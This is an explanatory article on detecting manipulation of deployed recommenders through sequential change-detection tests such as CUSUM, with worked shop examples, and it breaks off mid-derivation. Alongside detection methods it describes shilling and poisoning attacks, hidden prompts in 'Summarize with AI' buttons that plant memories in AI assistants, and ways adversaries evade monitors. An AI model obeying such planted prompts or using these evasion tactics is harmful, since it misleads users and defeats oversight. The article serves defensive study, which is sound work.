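# Detecting manipulation of a deployed recommender from the distribution of its recommendations

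## What is being monitored and what a sequential test does

A recommender is software that chooses which of many options to show a person, such as products in an online shop, videos, or routes on a map. Anyone who can influence those choices stands to gain, and a recommender under such influence shows some options more often than it otherwise would. Sequential change detection, a branch of statistics that grew out of factory quality control, provides tests for this kind of shift. The tests run while the recommender is in use, processing each recommendation in turn and raising an alarm once the evidence for a change is strong enough.

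A sequential test detects a change but does not by itself show malice, because a new model version or the start of the Christmas season also counts as a change. Gary Lorden and Keith Devlin described the task as determining that "a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations" (quoted in Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

For example, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two researchers in Australia, found that engagement with Elon Musk's posts on X, the social network he owns, jumped suddenly on 13 July 2024. Views rose by 138% and retweets by 238%. That same day, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump for president. The researchers compared Musk's account with other political accounts, which helps to rule out a general surge of interest in politics, but a surge of interest in Musk himself would produce much the same figures. According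 to The Independent, they wrote that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift". Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* also leaves open how far Musk used the platform to shape debate before the election.

### Actions and their distribution

A shop's front page might have a single slot, which the recommender fills from one of four categories: kitchenware, books, toys and garden tools. Each time a visitor loads the page, the recommender picks one category, and that choice is its action. In other systems, an action can be a whole list of products, a route or a suggested move in a game. The action distribution is the probability of each action, either overall or for a given kind of user. In this example, it is 40% kitchenware, 30% books, 20% toys and 10% garden tools.

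*Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Reinforcement Learning-Based Interactive Recommender Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same vocabulary for recommenders that learn by trial and reward. An action is an item or a set of items, and a "policy" is a probability distribution over items given the user's history. A recommender with no randomness in its software still has an overall action distribution, because it serves different users. If it always shows garden tools to gardeners, its overall distribution can shift in spring, when more gardeners visit, while the distribution for each kind of user stays the same.

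### How an adversary shifts the distribution

The oldest way to manipulate a recommender is through the data it learns from. An adversary opens fake accounts and has them rate or click on a chosen item, which researchers call shilling or poisoning. *Poisoning* also covers interference with the training process itself. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), for example, includes attacks that alter the gradients, the numerical corrections by which a model learns. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that a fake profile contains filler items besides the target so that the account resembles a real customer's. The same paper cites experiments in which researchers carried out shilling attacks on YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp, and it lists Amazon, Sony and eBay among the companies that have reported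 such attacks. Most of this research concerns promotion, since an adversary can demote an item by promoting its rivals.

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) separates poisoning, which acts at training time, from profile pollution, which acts on the finished model. Fake ratings don't change recommendations until the platform deploys a model that has learned from them. The shift a detector looks for may therefore appear on the day of a legitimate update or, if the model learns continuously, gradually over weeks.

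An adversary can also leave the model unchanged and alter its inputs. Cao and colleagues did this to a recommender built on Amazon review data, adding small disturbances to the strings of numbers that represent users and items. On beauty products, the most damaging of five attack methods cut a standard score of ranking quality from 4.65 to 2.70, while the least damaging cut it only to 4.57. They also measured how far each attack moved the distribution of the recommender's actions. Ranking the attacks by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by damage, from 0.604 for the most damaging to 0.016 for the least.

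This result is encouraging for monitoring actions, but it comes from five attacks on one dataset, all designed to degrade recommendations in general. An adversary who wants to promote a single product may benefit from a much smaller shift. Cao and colleagues' detector was a classifier trained on examples of attacks rather than a sequential test, and it carries no guarantee on its false alarm rate.

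Recommenders built on large language models read product descriptions, so sellers can try to manipulate them through the text they write. *GuardAgent* (2026) points out that tampering with the system itself generally takes privileged access, whereas sellers control their own item text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks attacks through text among the most prominent threats to such recommenders. Some newer systems also keep a memory between sessions, and *VirusCascade* (2026) describes attacks that corrupt this memory and mislead the system over many rounds. Companies already do something similar to general-purpose AI assistants by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source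 or recommend it first.

Finally, an adversary can replace the recommendations on their way to the users. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies this case and is among the few works that apply a sequential test directly to manipulated recommendations. The recommender is a mediator, such as a map server that suggests routes to drivers. It draws a combination of routes, one for each driver, from a known distribution, and tells each driver only their own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no driver gains by ignoring the advice if the others follow it. From some unknown step onwards, the adversary draws the combinations from a different distribution, chosen to hurt one particular driver. The evidence comes only from simulated games, including a standard traffic model of Sioux Falls.

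### Three observers

The operator of the platform sees the most. It has a log of every recommendation, can split the log by type of user, and knows when its engineers released a new model. But if the adversary swaps recommendations after the server logs them, the log will look normal throughout the attack, so the operator needs a record of what reached the user's screen.

A user sees only their own recommendations and the results of following them. In Kazari and colleagues' model, the victim sees only the sequence of her own payoffs. Those payoffs are still informative because a driver's travel time depends on the routes everyone else received as well as her own.

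An outside auditor, such as a researcher or regulator without access to the logs, has to query the system to see its recommendations, for instance with test accounts. Each query takes effort, so the auditor has to choose which ones to make. The alternative is to work from public counters, as Graham and Andrejevic did with more than 56,000 posts, according to The Independent. Such counters mix what the recommender showed with how people reacted to it, which is a large part of why Graham and Andrejevic's finding is hard to interpret.

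### The parts of the test

The baseline, q0, is the action distribution when nobody is tampering, and the attacked distribution, q1, is the one after tampering begins. Suppose an adversary wants the shop to sell more garden tools and doubles their share, so q1 is 35% kitchenware, 25% books, 20% toys and 20% garden tools. The change point, ν, is the unknown step at which the attack begins.

A stopping rule determines after each observation whether to raise the alarm, using only the data so far. The step T at which the alarm sounds depends on the recommendations observed, so it is random.

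The central difficulty is that every stopping rule must trade faster detection against more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, a change too small to see in a plot because the numbers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The paper applies CUSUM, a test that adds up evidence for a change, never lets the sum fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 steps after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner, but the sum had already crossed that level at step 112, which would have been a false alarm. These results come from a single simulated run, so 60 steps is not an average delay.

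The textbook version of the problem assumes that the observations are independent draws, from q0 before the change point and from q1 afterwards. Real recommendations are not fully independent, because what a shop shows a customer today depends on what the customer clicked on yesterday.

### Measuring false alarms and delay

The mean time to false alarm, γ, is the expected number of observations before an alarm when there is no attack. Many papers call it the average run length. If the shop makes 100,000 recommendations a day and its operator can tolerate one false alarm a month, γ should be about three million.

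Detection delay is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm, T − ν. It varies with the luck of the draw and with the moment at which the attack starts, so a guarantee needs a convention about which average to take. Two are in common use:

- Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, takes the worst case over past data. For every possible change point and every possible history before it, one computes the expected delay, counting an alarm before the change as zero. Lorden's criterion is the largest of these values.
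- Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, takes the delay given no earlier alarm. For every possible change point, one computes the expected value of T − ν over all histories in which the alarm has not yet sounded, each weighted by its probability. Pollak's criterion is the largest of these averages.

(Lorden's original definition adds one to the delay, so that an alarm on the very first attacked observation counts as a delay of one. Kazari and colleagues keep the extra one, while Xie and colleagues drop it.)

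A crude stopping rule shows how the two criteria differ. Suppose the operator counts garden tools in blocks of 1,000 recommendations and raises the alarm at the end of any block with more than 130. A normal block contains about 100. If an attack begins halfway through a block, the first half will usually contain about 50 garden tools and the attacked half about 100, so the alarm sounds at the end of that block, about 500 recommendations after the attack began. But if the first half happens to contain only 30, the expected total is 130, and about half the time the alarm is delayed until the end of the next block, 1,000 recommendations later. Such a first half hardly matters under Pollak's criterion because it is rare, whereas Lorden's criterion assumes the worst possible first half, even one with no garden tools.

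Lorden's criterion can never give a smaller value than Pollak's, so Xie and colleagues call it pessimistic. Moustakides (2008) argues in *Sequential change detection revisited* that the real difference between the two is how the change comes about. Pollak's criterion assumes that the time of the change is independent of the observations, while Lorden's allows the observations to trigger it. Pollak's assumption may well be reasonable for a machine part that wears out. But an adversary who can read the shop's counts will wait for the quiet half-block, so Lorden's criterion is appropriate there. Moustakides also warns that if a simulation fixes the start of the change without regard to the data, its results apply only when nobody is using the data to time the change.

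The choice of criterion also affects what mathematicians can prove. Under Lorden's criterion, a slight variant of CUSUM has the smallest possible delay for any γ, provided that the observations are independent and both distributions are known. Pollak's criterion has been harder to analyze. Pollak found a rule whose delay approaches the best possible as γ grows, but exact answers for finite γ existed only in special cases. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, characterized the best achievable delay in general, again for independent observations from known distributions. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) replaces average delay with a different objective, maximizing the probability that the alarm sounds within a fixed window after the change, and has both a Pollak version and a Lorden version.

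### How fast evidence accumulates

Detection time depends mainly on how much q1 differs from q0, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Suppose someone may have swapped a fair coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time. Heads has probability 0.6 with the swapped coin and 0.5 with the fair one, so each head adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to the log-likelihood ratio, a running tally of the evidence for a swap. Each tail adds ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. If the coin has been swapped, the tally grows on average by 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020 per toss. This average is D1, the KL divergence of the swapped coin from the fair one, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the coin is still fair, the tally falls on average by D0, the divergence in the other direction, which here is also about 0.020. CUSUM uses this shift from downward to upward drift to detect a change.

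| Chance of heads after the swap | D1 (nats per toss) | D0 (nats per toss) | Tosses until the average tally reaches 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | about 1,380 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.020 | about 340 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.51 | about 19 |

The last column is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, divided by D1. Halving the bias from ten percentage points to five cuts D1 to a quarter, so an adversary who settles for half the effect has four times as long before detection.

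The calculation for the shop is the same, but with four outcomes instead of two. Each garden tool adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693 to the tally, each kitchen product adds −0.134, each book adds −0.182, and each toy adds nothing because the share of toys did not change. The average under the attacked distribution is D1 ≈ 0.046 nats per recommendation, and D0 is about 0.039. The average tally reaches 1,000 to 1 after about 150 recommendations. An operator who logs 100,000 recommendations a day collects that many in about two minutes, while a customer who sees ten a day needs 15 days.

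That gap holds only if the attack affects every customer. If the adversary targets one customer in a hundred, the share of garden tools in the operator's overall log rises from 10% to 10.1%. D1 for the overall log then shrinks roughly 8,000-fold, so the operator needs about 1.2 million recommendations, or 12 days, to reach the same tally, while a targeted customer still needs 15 days.

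## Choosing what to measure

The shop's operator has to decide what counts as one observation. It could be the product on the page, its category, whether the customer bought anything, the numbers that represent the product inside the model, or the accounts whose ratings train the model. An attack that is obvious in one of these can leave another unchanged, so the choice determines D1, and therefore the speed of detection, before anyone picks a threshold.

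### Five streams

The log of individual actions is the natural place to start, because the adversary wants to change which products appear. It also keeps detail that category counts lose, and the operator can still add up the product counts by category later. The drawback is the number of possible actions. If a page lists ten products out of 1,000, there are about 10³⁰ possible lists, so nearly every list in the log will be new. In practice the operator has to treat each slot as a separate action, which ignores how products appear together.

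Exposure shares by category, such as the 10% for garden tools, need only a few baseline probabilities. They also stay the same when the shop replaces one model of spade with another, whereas a product-level baseline goes out of date.

Payoffs, such as a driver's travel time, are still affected if the adversary swaps recommendations after the server has logged them. But a large change in the recommendations may change payoffs only slightly. Suppose the shop's customers buy 2% of the garden tools they see and 5% of the other products. Doubling garden tools' share of recommendations then lowers the overall purchase rate from 4.7% to 4.4%. D1 is only 0.0001 nats for purchases, against 0.046 for categories, so the average tally reaches 1,000 to 1 after about 67,000 recommendations instead of 150. Purchases also vary with prices and paydays. Payoffs work better when each bad recommendation does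 a lot of harm, such as sending a driver into a traffic jam.

Many recommenders represent each product by a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar products have similar embeddings. If an adversary slightly promotes each of a hundred similar products, the number of times any one of them is recommended may not change noticeably, but the average embedding of the recommended products will drift towards theirs. Retraining can also change this average, even when the recommendations stay the same. In many models, predictions depend only on how user and product embeddings relate to each other, so a retrained model can rotate both sets together and still recommend exactly the same products. The operator therefore has to compute embeddings with the same frozen model throughout the test.

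Finally, the operator can watch the accounts and ratings that come in. This can give a warning before any recommendation changes, but the warning may also come too late. Lathia, Hailes and Capra, in *Temporal Defences for Robust Recommendations*, point out that earlier detectors assumed complete fake profiles, although an adversary can damage recommendations while still feeding in ratings. If the adversary instead replaces recommendations on their way to users, there may be no fake accounts to find.

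The operator can also probe accounts instead of only watching them. *Interactive System-wise Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats each user as a system that receives items and returns clicks. The method learns to choose items that normal users respond to alike, so that malicious users stand out. It compares users with one another rather than looking for a change point. One drawback is that customers see items the operator picked for diagnosis.

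### What grouping loses

Suppose the shop has only two garden tools, a spade and a pair of shears, each making up 5% of recommendations, and the adversary sells the shears. In the attack described earlier, garden tools rose from 10% to 20% of recommendations, while kitchenware and books fell. If the whole increase goes to the shears, their share rises from 5% to 15%.

D1 is 0.046 nats by category, as before, and 0.072 by product. In the product figure, the shears contribute 0.15 × ln 3 = 0.165, kitchenware contributes −0.047, books contribute −0.046, and everything else contributes nothing. This assumes that the proportions of products within the other categories stay the same. An operator who counts products needs about 95 recommendations to reach 1,000 to 1, instead of the 150 needed when counting categories.

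Grouping can never increase the divergence, because the product-level figure splits exactly into two parts:

D1(products) = D1(categories) + Σ q1(c) × D1(within c)

The sum runs over the categories c, where q1(c) is a category's share under attack and D1(within c) is the divergence between the attacked and normal proportions of products inside it. In the example, the split between shears and spade moves from 50–50 to 75–25, a divergence of 0.131. Multiplying by the 20% share of garden tools gives 0.026, the gap between 0.072 and 0.046. KL divergence is never negative, so every term in the sum is at least zero. Merging products drops these terms, so it keeps the full divergence only if the attack preserves the proportions within every category.

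A more careful adversary takes the shears' extra exposure only from the spade, raising the shears to 9% of recommendations and cutting the spade to 1%. Garden tools still make up exactly 10%, so D1 measured by category is zero, and a test on categories will raise an alarm no more often than it would without an attack. Measured by product, D1 is 0.037, and about 190 recommendations are enough to detect the attack.

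| What the operator counts | D1 if the shears gain 10 points from kitchenware and books | D1 if the shears gain 4 points from the spade |
|---|---|---|
| Every product | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Four categories | 0.046 | 0 |
| Shears against everything else | 0.070 | 0.014 |

The last row has only two groups, yet it does better than the four categories in both columns because it keeps the promoted product separate. An operator rarely knows which product that will be, but may have a short list of suspects, such as products from new sellers. It can run a separate count for each suspect, although this will produce more false alarms.

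### Why personalization breaks a single baseline

Suppose the shop shows garden tools to gardeners 46% of the time and to everyone else 6% of the time. In winter, gardeners make up 10% of visitors, and the overall share of garden tools is 10%. In spring, gardeners make up 35% of visitors, and the overall share is 20%. The overall share has doubled, as it did in the attack, but the recommender has not changed. A test with a fixed baseline of 10% would probably raise an alarm within a few hundred recommendations. A higher threshold would only postpone the false alarm, because the apparent evidence keeps growing as long as spring lasts.

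The same effect can hide a real attack. If gardeners fall to 2.5% of visitors in autumn, the normal overall share drops to 7%. An adversary could then raise the share by three percentage points for every customer and leave the overall share at exactly 10%.

With two types of user, the operator can test each type separately. But a recommender may also respond to a user's age, location, device and last ten clicks. Splitting the log by all of these would leave most groups with too few recommendations to test.

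### Scoring each action in its context

The remedy is to compare each recommendation with what the recommender would normally show that user at that moment, and then to monitor the result of the comparison:

1. Record the context of every action, including what the recommender knew about the user, the time, the page and the products in stock.
2. Find the normal probability of each possible action in that context, q0(a | x), where a is the action and x the context. This should come from a trusted copy of the recommender or from a model of its past behaviour. The live recommender won't do, because after tampering it may assign high probabilities to exactly the actions that the adversary wants.
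3. Compute the surprise of the action that the recommender took, −ln q0(a | x). Rare actions have high surprise.
4. Subtract the average surprise for that context, which one can calculate from q0.
5. Run a sequential test on the resulting scores.

Step 4 is easy to overlook, but without it a change of season could still cause a false alarm. If recommendations are classed only as "garden tool" or "anything else", a garden tool has a surprise of 0.78 nats for a gardener and 2.81 for anyone else. The average surprise is 0.69 for gardeners, whose recommendations are hard to predict, and 0.23 for everyone else. The average over all visitors would therefore rise from 0.27 in winter to 0.39 in spring, when more of them are gardeners. Step 4 makes the average score zero for both types of customer, so the mix no longer matters. If an adversary doubles the share of garden tools in non-gardeners' recommendations,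 from 6% to 12%, the average score for non-gardeners rises to 0.165.

An operator who knows how the attack would change the probabilities in each context can do better by replacing steps 3 and 4 with the log-likelihood ratio, ln(q1(a | x) / q0(a | x)). Without an attack, this ratio averages below zero in every context the attack would affect and is zero in the others, so a change in the mix of users can alter how fast the tally falls but can't make it rise on average.

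Surprise scores are another form of grouping, because they treat equally likely actions as the same. If the spade and the shears each have a probability of 5% in every context, the careful adversary can again avoid detection by moving exposure from one to the other, which leaves the scores unchanged. Promoting a product that is already very common lowers the average surprise, so the test has to look for decreases as well as increases.

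The adversary may also manipulate the context. If it alters customers' profiles to make them look like gardeners, garden tools become normal recommendations for those customers. This can even happen as a side effect, since customers who see more garden tools will click on more of them, and the recommender will then learn to treat them as gardeners. The operator should therefore prefer context that is hard to alter, such as purchases from before the monitoring began, and should monitor the mix of users separately.

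### Learning the normal probabilities

When the context includes a long history, nobody can write down q0(a | x) by hand, but a neural network can learn an approximation from normal operation. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) did this in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for teams of software agents playing simulated games. An adversary takes control of one agent, and its teammates have to detect this from its moves. In a recommender, a recommendation corresponds to a move, and the user's context corresponds to a teammate's observations.

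Each teammate has a network that predicts the probability of each possible next move by the agent from what that teammate can see. The researchers trained these networks on 20,000 games without an adversary. The score for a move is the logarithm of the ratio of its predicted probability to that of the most likely move. An alarm sounds when the average score over a window falls below a threshold, so the method is sequential.

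The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, where 1 means perfect separation of attacked games from normal ones and 0.5 means guessing. Against an adversary that chose moves purely to do damage, the AUC was between 0.979 and 1 in four game scenarios. In one scenario based on the video game StarCraft II, where a game lasts up to 150 steps, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average with a false positive rate close to zero. That rate is the share of normal games with a false alarm, so it doesn't translate directly into a mean time to false alarm for a recommender, which runs continuously.

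Kazari and colleagues also trained adversaries to avoid the detector. In three scenarios, the adversaries that stayed hidden did less damage. In the fourth, a food-collecting game, an adversary did as much damage as an unrestricted one, and the detector caught it in only about 20% of games.

Dividing by the probability of the most likely move only partly completes step 4, because the average score still depends on the context. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025), the follow-up paper, solves this for moves that consist of continuous quantities, such as the force of a motor. The network predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for each move. The score is minus half the squared distance between the actual move and the predicted average, with the distance scaled by the predicted spread. If moves follow the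 predicted distribution, the score has mean −d/2 and variance d/2 in every context, where d is the number of quantities in a move. Step 4 then only requires subtracting a constant, and a two-sided CUSUM can run on the result.

In four simulated games, this detector had an AUC of at least 0.993 against the most damaging attack. But in one of them, World Comm, its AUC was only 0.677 against an adversary that moved at random, even though that adversary cut the team's average reward from 37.6 to 30.4, about two-thirds of the loss from the most damaging attack. This result casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection.

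The same experiments also test grouping, because one of the rival detectors sorts each quantity into a few intervals. Against the most damaging attack in World Comm, the detector with intervals had an AUC of 0.821, compared with 0.995 for the one without. But against small adjustments to normal moves in another game, Tag, the detector with intervals did better, with an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.653. The inequality for KL divergence still holds, because it concerns the information in the data, not how well a particular score uses it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because the rival detector also used the older moving average instead of CUSUM.

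Both papers use simulations to show how error rates vary with the threshold, but neither proves a lower bound on the mean time to false alarm. They support conditional scoring, but only with evidence from games.

### Detectors tested on recommender data

In *Sequential Attack Detection in Recommender Systems*, Aktukmak, Yilmaz and Uysal (2021) applied a sequential test to real recommender data, but they tested incoming profiles rather than recommendations. Their method uses a latent variable model to summarize each user's ratings and attributes, such as age and gender, in a set of hidden numbers. It then computes a single statistic from each new profile and passes the sequence of statistics to a test similar to CUSUM. On three real datasets, the method outperformed existing detectors both at identifying fake profiles and at detecting attacks in sequence. In the abstract, Aktukmak et al. claim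 low false alarm rates but mention no guarantee, and they claim quick detection only for persistent attacks.

Detectors seem to work better when they combine several kinds of information. In the dissertation that contains this work, *Multimodal Data Fusion and Attack Detection in Recommender Systems*, Aktukmak reports that such detectors outperform those that use only rating patterns. To evade them, a fake account has to imitate plausible combinations of ratings and personal attributes, which is presumably harder than imitating ratings alone.

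*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) monitors embeddings instead. Matrix factorization gives every user and every item a short vector and predicts a rating by multiplying the two. When a block of new ratings for an item arrives, the method updates the item's vector while holding the user vectors fixed. It discards the block if the item's distance from a reference group of users then exceeds the original distance by more than 0.07. The method needs 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each group of users before it can start.

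Shams and Leith tested their method on two MovieLens collections of film ratings and a subset of Netflix data with 10,000 users and 1,000 films, averaging over 50 target items. At an attack size of 5%, the method detected every attack in which fake users imitated each film's average rating and gave the target the top score. When the fake users gave the target one point less than the maximum, detection fell to 86% on both MovieLens datasets but stayed at 100% on Netflix. An older detector that looks for groups of unusually similar profiles found none of these disguised attacks on MovieLens, because the fake users also rated popular films and so resembled real customers. Shams and Leith's method also failed at attack sizes below 1%. They argue that such small attacks hardly move the item's vector and so do little harm.

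The method decides after every block, so it is loosely sequential, but its threshold is not based on a target false alarm rate. When it caught 80% of the disguised attacks that imitated average ratings, its false alarm rate was just under 10% per block. Catching nearly all of them raised the rate to about 35%. If each of 1,000 products received one block of ratings a day, a 10% rate would mean 100 false alarms a day.

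In their experiments on Amazon data, Cao and colleagues measured the shift in the recommender's actions by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples that is close to zero when both come from the same distribution. They computed it on the embeddings of recommended items, averaging over 40 batches of 500, according to an extended version of the paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Recommender Systems* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021). This method compares finished samples and has no stopping rule.

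The extended version also weakens the case for using this distance as an alarm. In the original five attacks, a larger distance went with more damage, but a sixth attack, which swaps parts of the recommender's input with parts taken from another situation, did not fit this pattern. It had a distance of 0.232 but lowered the score for ranking quality only from 5.45 to 5.32, whereas an attack called Deepfool had a distance of 0.177 and cut the score to 3.28. The extended version reports a higher score for the untouched recommender than the original did. It also lists a distance of 0.121 for the untouched data against itself, well above the 0.016 for the mildest attack.

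Both papers use a trained classifier for detection instead. The researchers trained it on one type of attack and tested it on others. On beauty products, it caught 89% of examples from the attack it had trained on and 84% from Deepfool, but only 12% from the mildest attack. When the adversary interfered with only 11.8% of examples, the classifier caught 40% of them. If half of the test examples were normal, the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the normal ones. At that rate, a shop that makes 100,000 normal recommendations a day would get about 8,000 false flags daily.

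However, an operator can test whether the rate of flags has changed instead of treating each flag as an alarm. Neither paper includes such a test. Even the mildest attack raises the rate from about 8% to 12%, which gives a D1 of about 0.010 nats. If the flags were independent, the average tally would reach 1,000 to 1 after about 680 recommendations. Flags for the same customer are unlikely to be independent, so the actual number could be considerably higher.

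## Running the test when both distributions are known

In the simplest case, the operator knows what normal recommendations look like and exactly how an attack would change them. Few real operators know this much, but for those who do, mathematicians have found the best possible test and can predict how long it will take to detect an attack.

In the example from here on, the shop's baseline is the same as before, and the adversary moves five percentage points from kitchenware to garden tools:

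| Category | Baseline q0 | Attacked q1 | ln(q1/q0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchenware | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.1335 |
| Books | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Toys | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Garden tools | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.4055 |

D1 is 0.15 × 0.4055 − 0.35 × 0.1335, or about 0.0141 nats per recommendation. D0 is 0.40 × 0.1335 − 0.10 × 0.4055, or about 0.0129. This attack is harder to detect than the one that doubled the share of garden tools, where D1 was 0.046.

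### From Wald's test to CUSUM

CUSUM grew out of the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The SPRT chooses between two explanations for a series of observations. Here, either every recommendation came from q0 or every one came from q1. The tally starts at zero, and each recommendation adds its log-likelihood ratio, as in the coin example. The test stops and chooses q1 if the tally reaches an upper threshold, or q0 if it reaches a lower one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever explanation is true.

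The operator can't use the SPRT as it stands, because the attack may begin long after the test has ended in favour of q0. Removing the lower threshold so that the test keeps running doesn't help, because the tally would be at about −1,290 after one normal day of 100,000 recommendations. If an attack began the next morning, it would take about 91,000 recommendations to bring the tally back to zero.

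In 1954, E. S. Page proposed repeating the SPRT. Whenever the test ends in favour of q0 (no change), it restarts from zero, and the first time it ends in favour of q1 (a change), it raises an alarm. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* illustrates this with a series in which the test ends in favour of q0 at steps 5, 12 and 24, and in favour of q1 at step 30.

Page also suggested setting the lower threshold to zero. With a lower threshold of −2, the tally could be almost that low when an attack began, and it would then take about 140 recommendations to bring it back to zero. A threshold of zero avoids this delay because the tally never falls below zero. Page chose zero by intuition, and later authors proved him right.

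The result is CUSUM:

R(t) = max(0, R(t−1) + ln(q1(aₜ) / q0(aₜ))), starting from R(0) = 0

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and the alarm sounds the first time R(t) reaches the threshold h. The operator has to store only one number. Each recommendation takes one look-up in the table above, one addition and two comparisons, however long the test has been running.

### A few steps by hand

Suppose the first nine recommendations are as follows:

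| Step | Recommendation | Added to the sum | R(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kitchenware | −0.134 | 0 |
| 2 | Garden tool | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Book | 0 | 0.405 |
| 4 | Kitchenware | −0.134 | 0.272 |
| 5 | Kitchenware | −0.134 | 0.138 |
| 6 | Kitchenware | −0.134 | 0.005 |
| 7 | Kitchenware | −0.134 | 0 |
| 8 | Garden tool | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 9 | Garden tool | +0.405 | 0.811 |

At steps 1 and 7 the sum would have fallen below zero, so the test restarted. One garden tool raises the sum about as much as three kitchen products lower it. The shop normally recommends four kitchen products for every garden tool, so the sum tends to fall, but during the attack it recommends only 2.3 for every garden tool, so the sum tends to rise.

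As with the coin, D0 and D1 are the average rates at which the sum falls and rises. Before the attack, the sum falls by an average of 0.0129 per recommendation whenever it is well above zero. The restarts keep it from going negative, so it stays close to zero and exceeds 3 only about 4% of the time. After the attack begins, the sum rises by an average of 0.014 per recommendation.

For each possible starting point of an attack, the operator could add up the log-likelihood ratios from that point to the present. R(t) is the largest of these totals, or zero if they are all negative. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a paper on quantum systems, therefore describes CUSUM as a series of parallel SPRTs, each with no lower threshold. The largest total starts at the step just after R was last zero, so the operator can use that step as an estimate of when the attack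 began. In the table, it is step 8.

### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides showed

Page judged his rule by its mean time to a false alarm and its mean time to an alarm when the change is present from the first observation (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025, *Change, dependence, and discovery*). He did not prove that his rule was optimal.

Lorden supplied the first such proof in 1971, for large γ. He considered every stopping rule with a mean time to false alarm of at least γ and asked how small its worst-case delay could be. The answer is approximately

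ln γ / D1

and CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ achieves it. The ratio between the best possible delay and this formula approaches 1 as γ grows.

A threshold of ln γ is high enough to keep the mean time to false alarm at or above γ. A cycle is the stretch from one restart to the next. Without an attack, the chance that a cycle ends at h instead of at zero is at most e^−h, because normal data are rarely e^h times more probable under q1 than under q0. On average, at least e^h cycles pass before a false alarm. Each contains at least one recommendation, so the mean time to false alarm is at least e^h, which equals γ when h = ln γ. During an attack, the sum climbs by D1 per recommendation and reaches the threshold after about ln γ / D1 recommendations. The harder half of Lorden's proof shows that no other rule can do substantially better.

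Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, stronger protection against false alarms adds little to it. In the example, making γ ten times larger adds only about 160 recommendations to the delay. Halving D1 doubles the delay.

The law doesn't depend on Lorden's pessimistic way of measuring delay. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same lower bound for Pollak's criterion, which averages over past data.

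Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that even when γ is not large, CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay of any rule whose mean time to false alarm is at least as long as its own. For very small γ, the result requires the slight variant of CUSUM mentioned earlier, which allows thresholds of zero or below. In the example, the variant is needed only if γ is less than 10, because even with the lowest positive threshold, CUSUM waits for the first garden tool.

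In CUSUM, past recommendations affect the delay only through the current value of R, which cannot fall below zero. The worst time for an attack to begin is therefore whenever R is zero, including at the start of the test. Page's average for a change present from the first observation thus equals Lorden's worst case, so an operator can estimate the worst case by simulating attacks that begin at step 1.

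An adversary who can read R gains little from doing so. By the approximations in the next part, waiting until R is zero to attack delays the alarm by only about 35 recommendations compared with attacking at a random moment. Under the block-counting rule described earlier, a well-timed attack could delay the alarm by 1,000 recommendations.

### How long detection takes

If the operator wants γ to be one million, ln γ is 13.8, and Lorden's formula gives a delay of 13.8 / 0.0141, or about 980 recommendations. That is much too pessimistic. More accurate approximations, which appear in Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, are

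γ ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D0

delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / D1

With γ set to one million recommendations, the formula for γ gives h ≈ 9.5, and the formula for the delay then gives about 600 recommendations. At 100,000 recommendations a day, γ is ten days and the delay is about nine minutes.

Both formulas follow from the restarts. The mean time to an alarm is the average length of a cycle divided by the chance that a cycle ends at h. To find these two quantities, put the lower threshold at −ε, just below zero, and assume that the sum always lands exactly on a threshold. The derivation of the formula for γ then has three steps:

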